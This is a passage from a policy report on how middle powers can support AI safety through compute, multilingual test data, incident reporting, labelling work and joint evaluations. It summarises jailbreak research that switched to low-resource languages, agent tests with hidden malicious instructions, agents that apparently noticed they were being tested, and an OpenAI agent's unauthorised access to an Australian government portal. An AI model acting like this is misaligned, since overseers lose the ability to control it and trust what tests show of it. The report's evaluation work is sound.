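Britain lends its own processors through Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol. The AI Security Institute gave time on it to Geodesic Research, a non-profit whose paper *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) credits that access with making the work possible. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the project credits to use their models. Most time on Isambard-AI goes to other work. *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call from Britain's research funding agency, UKRI, offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours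 for up to a year. Its priorities include fusion, medicine and materials science, but not AI safety. A smaller award provides 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, and neither includes any money.

These awards are also for people in Britain. The call for larger projects accepts only UK-based applicants, and the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* requires projects to take place in the country and aim to benefit it. These terms make sense for a machine that taxpayers funded, but they mean that the compute goes mostly to domestic projects.

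Public computing programmes elsewhere have similar aims. Jupiter is running, and the EU has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, largely to support European science and industry. Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, announced in December 2024, set aside C$2 billion to build domestic capacity and help Canadian companies and researchers get computing time. Safety researchers may qualify for some of this, but neither programme is mainly for them.

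The newest agreement between third countries creates no legal obligations. On 12 November 2026 the British and Norwegian AI ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which commits them to "explore collaboration". Its passage on compute covers commercial hosting of national machines and public workloads, and trials of new chips from either country. Under a separate passage, the AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share good practice in testing. Neither passage includes compute for safety work, although Norway's clean energy could make it a good host if the two governments added that.

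The largest recent offer went the other way, from leading firms to a third country. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in model credits to a new British biosecurity initiative, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. That is 40 times the value of the Alignment Project's original cloud credits. The credits probably cost the two companies less than their face value, since the companies are giving away their own product.

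No government appears to have a scheme to lend compute for repeating a developer's computations. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* is a private call for proposals worth about $10 million. It lists neutral verification among the roles for middle powers, so it could fund some of the groundwork.

### Objections and replies

For small projects and tests of closed models, a cash grant is largely as good as lent compute. Researchers can use it to rent processors, and it can also pay salaries. Lending makes more sense when a government already owns a machine with idle time, because an hour on it costs the government little more than the electricity, while the researcher would have to pay the market price. It also helps researchers who need many linked processors at once and can't easily rent them. Lent compute adds little where cloud capacity is plentiful.

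A second difficulty is that developers can't safely move closed models to outside machines. This rules out some of the most valuable research, such as studying the internal workings of the newest closed models on those machines. But evaluators can still test these models remotely, and researchers can also study open-weight models, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate are only a few months to a year behind the frontier in performance. Much of what researchers learn from open-weight models probably applies to closed models of similar ability, though someone still has to check.

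Proposals to pool compute try to solve a related problem, states' reluctance to hand over their data or machines. The essay on the OECD site points to a collaboration on federated learning between the University of Bristol and GENCI, France's supercomputing agency. Each centre trains a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes, so the data stays in the country and each state controls its own hardware. The essay proposes this for building frontier AI, not for safety research. Federated learning also protects the data better than the model, because every centre normally holds a copy of the model, so it would not persuade a frontier developer to share its parameters.

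Safety research needs a much simpler pool. Most of the work consists of separate experiments, so Germany could run one project and Britain another without linking their machines. The states would need a common application form, an agreed way to rank projects and a promise from each to reserve some computing hours for foreigners, which Britain's current rules would not allow.

Lent compute may also advance AI capabilities. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration* used its 10,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI to find better ways of training models with reinforcement learning. The amount of computing hardly matters, since Colossus 2 at its projected size could do as much in under half a minute. The training methods matter more, because a leading developer can apply a good one at a far larger scale. Lenders can reduce the risk by reviewing proposals for their likely effects as well as their quality before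 granting time, but they can't remove it, because methods that make a model more reliable often make it more useful.

Export licences are harder to get around. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips, and the United States could refuse to license the next generation or attach conditions to it. This risk is tolerable for ordinary safety research, because Washington has little reason to block such work and an installed machine will keep running for years. Cloud credits are more exposed, because the provider can suspend an account at any time. Pooling among third countries helps little if they all buy from the same supplier, and the £18 million Britain has promised for a chip design academy will not soon change their reliance on that supplier.

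The dependence would matter most if a third country offered to check an agreement between the United States and China. It would probably need American chips to repeat an American training run, and it might need Huawei chips to repeat a Chinese one. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Needing both kinds of chips would make the third country dependent on both of the states it was checking, and either could end the inspections by refusing to supply them. The two governments would have to guarantee that supply in the agreement, preferably by delivering the chips before the first inspection.

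## Data: languages, incident reports and human labelling

Many countries could lend processors, but much of the data that safety work needs comes from particular people and places. Swahili speakers can tell whether a model's answer in Swahili is dangerous. Staff in hospitals and government offices see what goes wrong when an AI system fails there. Workers in Nairobi have read descriptions of violence and abuse so that models could learn to recognise them. These suppliers have little bargaining power, because a developer that has their data can copy it indefinitely.

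### Test material in other languages

Developers built their early safety filters mainly for English, so users could get round them by switching languages. In 2023 Yong and colleagues at Brown University used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests, sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4 and translated the replies back. Fewer than 1 percent of the requests succeeded in English, but 79 percent succeeded when an attacker could try several low-resource languages, such as Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. Low-resource languages are those with little text available for training. Bengali often counts as one, although more than 200 million people speak it.

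The simplest way to get test material in another language is to translate existing prompts. For MultiJail, a benchmark from 2023, native speakers translated 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages. Testers send each prompt to a model, and a person or another model marks the reply as safe or unsafe. Some test builders also change a scenario's places and institutions to those of another country, which they call transcreation.

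The early safety gap between low-resource and high-resource languages has narrowed. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a study of transcreation in national security and public safety tests, includes a rerun of MultiJail on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, covering 81,900 pairs of prompts and replies. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the difference in unsafe replies between low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and high-resource ones was at most 1 percent.

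A translated list of plainly harmful requests is therefore of little additional use to those three companies now. But MultiJail has been public for three years, so developers may have trained their models on it, and it covers only ten languages. It also measures only whether a model refuses. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing multilingual benchmarks for this, because they miss cases where a model accepts a user's dangerous premise. Suppose someone writes that a local herbal remedy has cured their diabetes and asks how to store the insulin they no longer need. The request itself is harmless, but a safe answer would question the cure. Writing such a test requires someone who knows which remedies people use locally.

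Third countries can contribute most by supplying local knowledge, such as knowledge of their languages. For example, a Singapore government team built LionGuard 2, a content filter for the languages and slang of Singapore. *AfriGuard* (2026) addresses safety and refusal in African languages. The International Network has also run joint tests in several languages.

The material is mainly for testing, but developers can also use it to train their models. Once they do, testing with it no longer shows how a model handles questions it hasn't seen. A supplier can delay this by keeping the questions private and giving the developer only the scores. Testing a closed model still sends the questions to the developer's servers, so the supplier would have to keep writing new ones.

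### Reports of harm

An incident report describes something that went wrong with an AI system in use or in a test, mainly to warn others and help developers prevent it from happening again. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes reporting, a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, from the continuing exchange of information among companies, researchers and governments. The Forum is an industry body whose six members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

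By late 2026 several systems were operating or under construction, each with different contributors and readers.

| System | Who files | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor | Volunteers, and editors or software working from news articles | Anyone |
| Frontier Model Forum exchange | The six member companies | The same six companies |
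| EU duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk | The models' developers | EU authorities |
| State laws such as California's | Mainly frontier developers | State officials |
| OpenAI's reports on misbehaving models | OpenAI, after an internal review | Anyone |
| US–China channel, announced in September 2026 | The two governments | The two governments |

The public databases are the only systems in the table that a small country can both contribute to and fully access. The OECD intends its monitor to give policymakers evidence for safer AI. But the databases hold mostly high-level information, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, while the detailed records stay inside companies.

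Incident databases also have uneven coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that reliance on the media leads databases to over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three public collections, and found that these collections also depend on English-language sources. That study did not record countries, so it can't show how large the gap in coverage is.

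*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains how incidents go unrecorded. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and get the account to a person who will report it. If half of all incidents pass each step, only an eighth reach the database. The paper's example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No victim can afford a lawsuit, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

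Missing reports also delay the warning for countries that do report. Suppose a fault in a widely used model causes one incident a week, each time in one of ten countries at random, and analysts need three reports to recognise the pattern. If all ten countries report, this takes three weeks. If five report, it takes six weeks on average, and if only two do, fifteen. Meanwhile, incidents continue in all ten countries, including those that report. Analysts might never learn of a fault that appears only in the language of a non-reporting country.

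Some faults are hard to see from any one place. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticised draft EU guidance for assuming that a single system causes each incident. It gives the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which pushed up prices by reacting to one another. A report from one company would show only that its own algorithm had followed the market.

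CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some of its models' unauthorised actions, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after third parties had reported them. But an affected country may not notice an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that Singapore and other countries then asked the major companies to share details immediately. OpenAI agreed to alert those affected as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred, but did not commit to a deadline.

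OpenAI's own disclosure scheme has the same weakness. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need minor investigation within twelve. It has no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those where it may need to notify someone outside the company.

The US–China channel may carry little information. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that neither country's leading companies provide the information it would need, and that no US federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents to the government. A White House working group has since called reporting a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no way to enforce it.

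The newest arrangement open to third countries is a French-led declaration from November 2026, whose signatories promise early warning of "serious cyber and AI control incidents". They include Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and Canada, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. The declaration is voluntary, and a Canadian law professor said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that it would not work without regulators to follow it up.

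There is disagreement over whether companies should have to report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The Forum would leave them mostly to voluntary exchange, because broad duties produce too many reports and may discourage companies from speaking openly. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends mandatory reporting and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. According to the paper, California officials found that even the breach of Hugging Face in July fell below the state's reporting threshold. The Forum's worry about volume is reasonable, but its exchange is closed to third countries, so under its approach they would learn of a near miss only if a company chose to tell them.

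### The people who label harmful material

Developers use human judgements in two main ways when training AI systems. In the first, workers sort passages into categories such as hate speech or sexual abuse, and developers train a filter on the labelled passages to catch similar text. In the second, workers choose the better of two answers from a model, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Both methods help make a model refuse harmful requests. Workers also grade answers in safety tests.

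The best-documented case of labelling for AI safety involves Sama, an outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had hired Sama in late 2021 to label descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse for a filter that became part of ChatGPT. Under contracts worth about $200,000, OpenAI was to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Workers described lasting distress, and one had recurring visions after reading an account of child abuse. Sama ended the work early, in February 2022.

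Sama disputed parts of this. It said that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, that the $12.50 also covered supervisors and infrastructure, and that counselling was available. OpenAI said that it took workers' mental health seriously and that Sama was responsible for managing pay and support.

There is more evidence about content moderators, who review published social media posts. Their work has a different purpose from data labelling, but they see similar material. Sama employed moderators for Facebook in Nairobi, and in 2023 about 200 of its former moderators sued over low pay, long hours and inadequate psychological support. Their claim is for $1.6 billion, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). A Kenyan psychiatrist who assessed 144 former moderators for the case diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in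 all of them. This is strong evidence of harm to these people, but it can't show how common such harm is among moderators generally, because everyone assessed was involved in the lawsuit.

Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that Meta, Facebook's parent company, could be sued in the country. The main case was still in court on 19 October 2026. The allegations then included human trafficking and union-busting, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). No Kenyan court appears to have decided yet whether the companies must pay damages. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a similar claim by moderators in the United States.

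Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Meta says it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard in each market and to provide trained counsellors on site.

By 2026 Sama had stopped moderating content but still labelled AI training data for Meta, including footage from Meta's smart glasses. In February Swedish newspapers reported that Kenyan workers had seen users undressing in that footage. Meta later ended the contract, and in April Sama announced 1,108 redundancies. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, according to LiFO's *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*, a Greek account based on the Guardian's reporting. Some employees blamed colleagues who had talked to the press, a worker told PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya*. Talking to the press also breaches workers' confidentiality agreements,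 which helps explain why so little is known about safety labelling.

Perrigo (2026) reported on 9 November 2026, in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, that Sama was winding down. Any award against Sama may now be hard to collect, so the ruling on Meta matters more to the claimants. Kenyan workers have also begun to organise through the Data Labelers Association, the subject of Koebler's (2026) *'AI Is African Intelligence'*.

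Labellers have little bargaining power even when their work is valuable, because developers can hire people in another country and increasingly use models instead. Anthropic's 2022 paper *Constitutional AI* described training a model to be harmless using another model's judgements instead of human labels for harmful answers. People still wrote the principles and supplied other judgements, but developers needed less of the most distressing human labour.

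### The bird-flu precedent

Influenza changes constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. For decades countries sent these free to a network of laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories tracked how the virus was changing and prepared strains for vaccine makers. Around the start of 2007 Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending its samples. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and Indonesia expected that it could not afford or obtain enough of the vaccine.

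Indonesia had used its contribution as leverage, and other countries could no longer track how the virus was changing in the place where it was killing the most people. But this also got the other side to negotiate. In 2011 WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share samples and the companies that use them give something in return.

The framework does this in two ways. A vaccine or antiviral maker that receives samples from the network signs a contract with WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list. It can, for example, donate a share of its vaccine output during a pandemic (normally at least 10 percent), reserve a share at affordable prices, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also together pay half of its running costs, a sum set at $28 million a year. Most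 of the money goes to laboratories and preparations in countries that need them.

The payments have been arriving since 2012. Contracts with manufacturers have also secured rights to roughly 400 million doses of vaccine in a future influenza pandemic, enough to give one dose to about 5 percent of the world's population. There has been no influenza pandemic since 2009, so nobody yet knows whether companies and their home governments would release those doses in an emergency.

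The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's member states adopted in May 2025, extends the idea to other pathogens. Participating manufacturers would give WHO access to a target of 20 percent of their output during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. But countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target for completing it.

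Much of the dispute concerns genetic sequences. Laboratories can often start work on a vaccine from a pathogen's sequence data, without a physical sample. Developed countries have pressed for rapid and, in some proposals, anonymous access to this data. Developing countries want users to register and sign enforceable contracts, since nobody can collect payment from an unknown user. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*, citing the campaign group Third World Network, lists the developed-country bloc as the EU, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Most of these are middle powers that side with data users in the pathogen talks, though they would be asking leading AI developers for something in return for their own data.

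### How AI data differs from virus samples

Indonesia was in a strong position because companies needed new samples from it as the virus changed. But a developer needs to receive a set of Swahili test questions only once, as with a genetic sequence. The supplier should therefore settle terms in advance or offer something that needs renewing, such as new questions every few months. The same applies to a country handing over a finished testing tool.

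Substitutes are also easier to find. A developer can hire Swahili speakers in London or have a model write the questions, though the model may miss local knowledge. Reports of harm are harder to replace, because only the people affected may know what happened. But when an agent breaks into a computer system, the developer often has its own record, as OpenAI did in the Australian case. A country's reports are most useful when they cover harm that doesn't show up in the developer's logs, such as when a patient follows bad medical advice.

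Countries that share viruses can negotiate through a common organisation, but countries that supply AI data have no equivalent. Developers buy labels from private companies, so Kenya's government had no stock of labels to withhold and could have stopped the trade only by putting its own citizens out of work.

Some AI data suppliers have an advantage over Indonesia, which needed a promise of doses because vaccine runs out, whereas a safer model can serve everybody who uses it. If Kenyan testers find a fault in a model's Swahili answers and the developer fixes it, Swahili speakers benefit without a contract, although the developer then has little reason to pay for the tests. The labellers who suffered in making a filter gain little in this way, since millions of other people benefit from it just as much.

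States have so far negotiated modest returns. Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with Singapore covers technical exchanges on testing and incident response, but The Straits Times reports that it gives the country no priority access to unreleased models. Australia is working with OpenAI on reporting procedures after learning of a breach three months late. Neither arrangement resembles the influenza framework, in which companies accept contractual duties before they receive samples.

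## Evaluation: testers, tools and joint exercises

An evaluation needs test questions, but someone also has to put them to a model, judge the replies and keep sensitive results secure. A small institute can rarely do all of this alone. Since 2024, ten public bodies have tried sharing the work, and their joint exercises are the best evidence so far of what different contributors add.

### What an outside evaluation needs

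Evaluators can usually only send prompts to a model and read its replies. Deeper access lets them study the model's internal workings, which helps answer questions that replies alone can't settle, such as whether the model behaves well only because it has recognised that it is being tested.

The evaluator also needs tasks, computing time, and software that sends the tasks to the model, records the replies and calculates scores. Testing an agent (a model that plans and uses tools by itself) takes more software, because the evaluator has to build an environment with files, accounts and websites for the agent to use. People with the right knowledge have to judge at least some of the replies. Many evaluators have a second language model (an LLM judge) assess most of them, which is cheap, but people need to check its work. The evaluator also has to keep the results secure, because a record of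 successful attacks on a model's safeguards would help an attacker.

| Part of an evaluation | What a small institute can supply alone |
|---|---|
| Access to the model | Open-weight models, and closed models after release; anything earlier or deeper depends on the developer |
| Tasks | Tasks based on local languages, laws and crimes |
| Software | Free tools, if it has engineers to adapt them |
| Computing time | Enough for open-weight models of moderate size |
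| Judges | Native speakers and local professionals; weapons specialists are scarcer |
| Secure handling | Storage for ordinary results; weapons-related results need vetted staff and secure premises |

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that some needed very little equipment. A South African team labelled more than 115,000 tweets in five languages and tested models on them, using university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteer labellers. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 GPU-hours for a study of speech recognition, and a foundation paid for them. Both teams chose their own methods and published without restrictions.

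It is harder to keep testing as new models come out. All twelve projects relied on grants, credits or other resources with an end date. None had all three of dedicated computing, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's AI safety institute has the team and the mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of dedicated computing.

Some projects also depended on the companies whose models they tested. The African research community Masakhane tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in six African languages. OpenAI provided free credits, and several of the paper's co-authors worked there. These ties don't show that OpenAI influenced the results, but a team that hopes for more credits has a reason to avoid upsetting the supplier. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party evaluations, therefore requires that evaluators be free to choose their methods and present their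 results, and that they have adequate access, computing and time.

### The exercises of November 2024 and February 2025

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It took its new name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The US member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted that meeting. CAISI (2026) said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

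In the first joint exercise, a pilot in November 2024, the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. The US institute ran the multilingual part in 14 languages, and the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Other members gave advice, but the pilot report doesn't name them.

The February 2025 exercise was much larger. Singapore and Japan led a multilingual strand, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the multilingual results. Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Of the 699 prompts in the full set, 251 were jailbreaks (attempts to make a model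 ignore its instructions or safeguards), and the rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts. For each language with the full set, the two models together produced about 1,400 replies for people to judge.

Reviewers counted a reply as acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm. On average across languages, 85.1 percent of one model's replies were acceptable, compared with 73.7 percent of the other's (the institutes did not disclose which was which). Results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15 percent of those in English. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable replies only about half the time. On privacy, English trailed the best other language by about 8 percent for one model and 14 percent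 for the other.

The LLM judge disagreed with human reviewers more than 5 percent of the time in six of the ten languages. Japanese had the highest rate, 18.9 percent, followed by Telugu at 15 percent. These overall rates understate how often the judge missed bad replies. Human reviewers found 81 of one model's 400 Japanese replies unacceptable, and the judge missed 40 of them. It missed 19 of the other model's 30 unacceptable replies. The Japanese team considered the judge promising as a screening tool because it never rejected a reply that people had accepted. But it missed about half of the bad replies, so it can't replace human reviewers. The absence of false alarms may also be misleading, because the reviewers could see the judge's verdicts while making their own.

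### Testing agents in July 2025

The third exercise tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a strand led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and one led by Britain on cybersecurity.

For the first strand, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. One agent used a large closed model and the other a smaller open-weight model. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests that required the agent to read material containing a hidden malicious instruction. In a third group, the request was innocent but the agent could easily carry it out unsafely, for example by posting a file of tweets when one of them contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so no real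 money moved when an agent tried to send it.

The closed model passed 33 to 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged about 46 percent. The open-weight model passed 14 to 35 percent and averaged about 23 percent. In the February exercise, some combinations of model and harm category had reached about 99 percent. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so their results aren't precisely comparable.

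The low pass rates reflect execution failures as well as poor safety. An agent failed some harmless tasks if it couldn't operate the tools, and in English about 30 percent of harmless tasks ended in execution failures. Errors in translating the tools caused some of these failures. A more competent agent could therefore score higher without being more cautious.

Agents' behaviour was harder to judge than conversation. The two LLM judges disagreed with people in about 23 and 28 percent of cases on average, and the highest rate for any language was 41 percent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin. Some agents appeared to realise they were in a simulation. In English, this happened at least twice with the closed model and five times with the open-weight one.

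The cybersecurity strand examined how an evaluator's choices affect the score. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, Britain, Australia and the European AI Office tested two open-weight models on two public benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. They then varied settings such as the randomness of the model's output and the amount of text it could process. Greater randomness made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Raising the text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) led to almost no additional successes. Faults in the test computers occurred in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

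### Who did what

The next table summarises the roles that Adan and colleagues found in the records of the two larger exercises.

| Member | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Co-led the multilingual strand; ran all ten languages; wrote the guide for reviewers | Led the fraud and leakage strand; ran the main tests; wrote the guides for reviewers |
| Japan | Co-led the multilingual strand; translated one dataset into ten languages; ran its own tests in Japanese | Checked the English judgements; translated and judged Japanese |
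| United Kingdom | Led and ran the cybersecurity strand | Led and ran the cybersecurity strand |
| Australia | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran cybersecurity tests; checked the English judgements |
| France | Supplied a cybersecurity benchmark; judged French | Supplied tasks; tested another model and new instructions for the judge; judged French |
| South Korea | Judged Korean; translated cybersecurity tasks | Tested the effects of randomness and model size; checked the English judgements; judged Korean |
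| European AI Office | Commented on the cybersecurity analysis | Ran cybersecurity tests |
| Canada | Translated and judged Cantonese and Farsi | Translated and judged Farsi; analysed cybersecurity records |
| Kenya | Judged Kiswahili | Wrote ten fraud tasks; translated and judged Kiswahili; analysed cybersecurity records |
| United States | Commented on the cybersecurity analysis | Did not take part |

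Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July strand on fraud and leaks. They were the strand's only tasks that a member wrote from scratch. The others came from public benchmarks, which developers may already have used in training. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules.

Adan and colleagues say this division of work leaves a "control gap", in which a country contributes to an evaluation but cannot decide its methods or continue it afterwards. No record shows Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Canada is a high-income country, which suggests that national income isn't the whole explanation. The records don't show whether either country's institute wanted to run models, and reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other participants'.

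Singapore could run Kenya's tasks as well as Kenya could, so this division of work probably did little harm to the joint result. It matters more when Kenya wants to check that result or test next year's model. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one strand. Access to open-weight models would cost little, and time working with Singapore's engineers might help Kenya more than a large grant for hardware.

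### What an English-speaking institute would have missed

In Japan's results, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese but only 26.3 percent in English. South Korea found a similar weakness. Of the 127 cases in which an attack worked in only one of the two languages, 98 were in Korean and 29 in English.

An institute that looks only at the average can miss such differences. The French team found an overall gap of only about 1 percent between French and English, but the models did 6 to 8 percentage points better in French on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points better in English against jailbreaks.

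Other findings depended on understanding the replies. Kenyan reviewers saw a model begin a reply with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), which the LLM judge did not count as a refusal. They also saw models give part of a dangerous answer before declining. Reviewers in several languages noticed that models avoided blunt refusals, which would be impolite, and a judge looking for a flat "no" could easily misread their replies.

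The Canadian team found a legal problem with one prompt, which treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a breach of copyright. The copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so copying the poem there was legal. The original rules, applied strictly, would still have penalised a model for answering fully.

An English-speaking institute could have found some of this by paying translators. In the pilot, the US institute measured the gap in Yoruba and Swahili, with no documented African role in that analysis. Translators would have been less likely to notice the legal error or the cultural reasons for an indirect refusal. The exercises also lacked an Indian institute, although they covered Telugu and Hindi. India could add more in those languages than another European member.

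The exact figures are of little use for judging the models of late 2026, especially because the safety gap between languages has narrowed at the leading American developers. The lessons about method should last longer. Some were already in use by July 2025, when Singapore kept the LLM judges' verdicts off the reviewers' main sheet.

### Shared guidance and shared tools

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 as it completed its first best-practice guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance is meant for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

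UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) recommends that evaluators decide what they want to learn before choosing a benchmark, and that they keep settings and scoring rules comparable. They should also try repeatedly to bring out a model's full ability, since a low score may only mean that the instructions were poor. The last part covers running tests, keeping records and finding faults. The guidance gives a new institute a cheap way to avoid mistakes that others have already made.

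Canada, France, Singapore and the European AI Office each wrote a companion paper. France's advises institutes with few resources to ask which decision a test will inform and whether any result would change it, and to begin with light tests that show whether a longer study is worthwhile. Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends publishing enough for readers to understand and trust a result, though the Canadian institute would withhold weapons-related test data and details of successful jailbreaks. Singapore's covers testing whole AI systems, including their tools and safeguards, and not just the underlying model. In February, UK AISI had reported that Network members agreed evaluators should do this but had not settled on a method. The Network plans to focus on agents next.

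Adan and colleagues found no Network-wide exercise after July 2025, but two members, Singapore and South Korea, have since worked together on a smaller scale. Their joint paper, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), follows up the finding in *Advancing Methodologies* that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The two institutes gave agents 12 routine office and web tasks, such as helping a new employee join a company, and looked for five kinds of leak. Each institute contributed scenarios, test environments and scoring criteria. Two institutes can organise such a project more easily than ten, and both can then repeat it.

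Software may spread further than any other contribution. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free program for building and running evaluations. Users supply the tasks, a method for getting the model to attempt them and a scoring rule, and can then run the same test on models from different companies. Inspect can also give agents isolated environments to work in. METR, the American evaluator, has moved its tests from its own software to Inspect. An accompanying public library, Inspect Evals, offers ready-made versions of many benchmarks.

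The institute also developed HiBayES, a statistical method that the cybersecurity strand used to estimate uncertainty in its results, and released an Engineering Playbook for evaluators in 2026. The multilingual tests ran on Moonshot, Singapore's free toolkit. These tools save an institute from writing its own software, but they do not give it access to closed models or people who can judge the models' replies.

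### Agreements between institutes

Institutes also make agreements in pairs, usually to exchange information about what they have found or how they work. This is easier than joint testing, in which both institutes work on the same evaluation of a model, as Singapore and South Korea did.

Britain and Australia signed a memorandum in May 2026. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports that it provides for staff exchanges, shared findings on what AI models can do, and joint research, including on new ways to test and measure the models. This goes further than exchanging information, but researching testing methods together is not yet testing a particular model together.

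Britain and Canada were more cautious about testing in their October 2026 agreement. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they promise only to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. They do commit to regularly exchange information on frontier capabilities, risks and evaluation methods. They will also work on common security standards and share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

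Exchanging findings can still be valuable. If Britain tells Canada that a certain test computer tends to fail, Canada may save weeks of work. For sensitive findings, a trusted channel may matter more than a joint exercise. But if Canada receives only Britain's conclusions, it can't tell whether they are right. A staff exchange would help, because a Canadian who had spent six months on the British team would know how the team reached its conclusions.

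### Private evaluators

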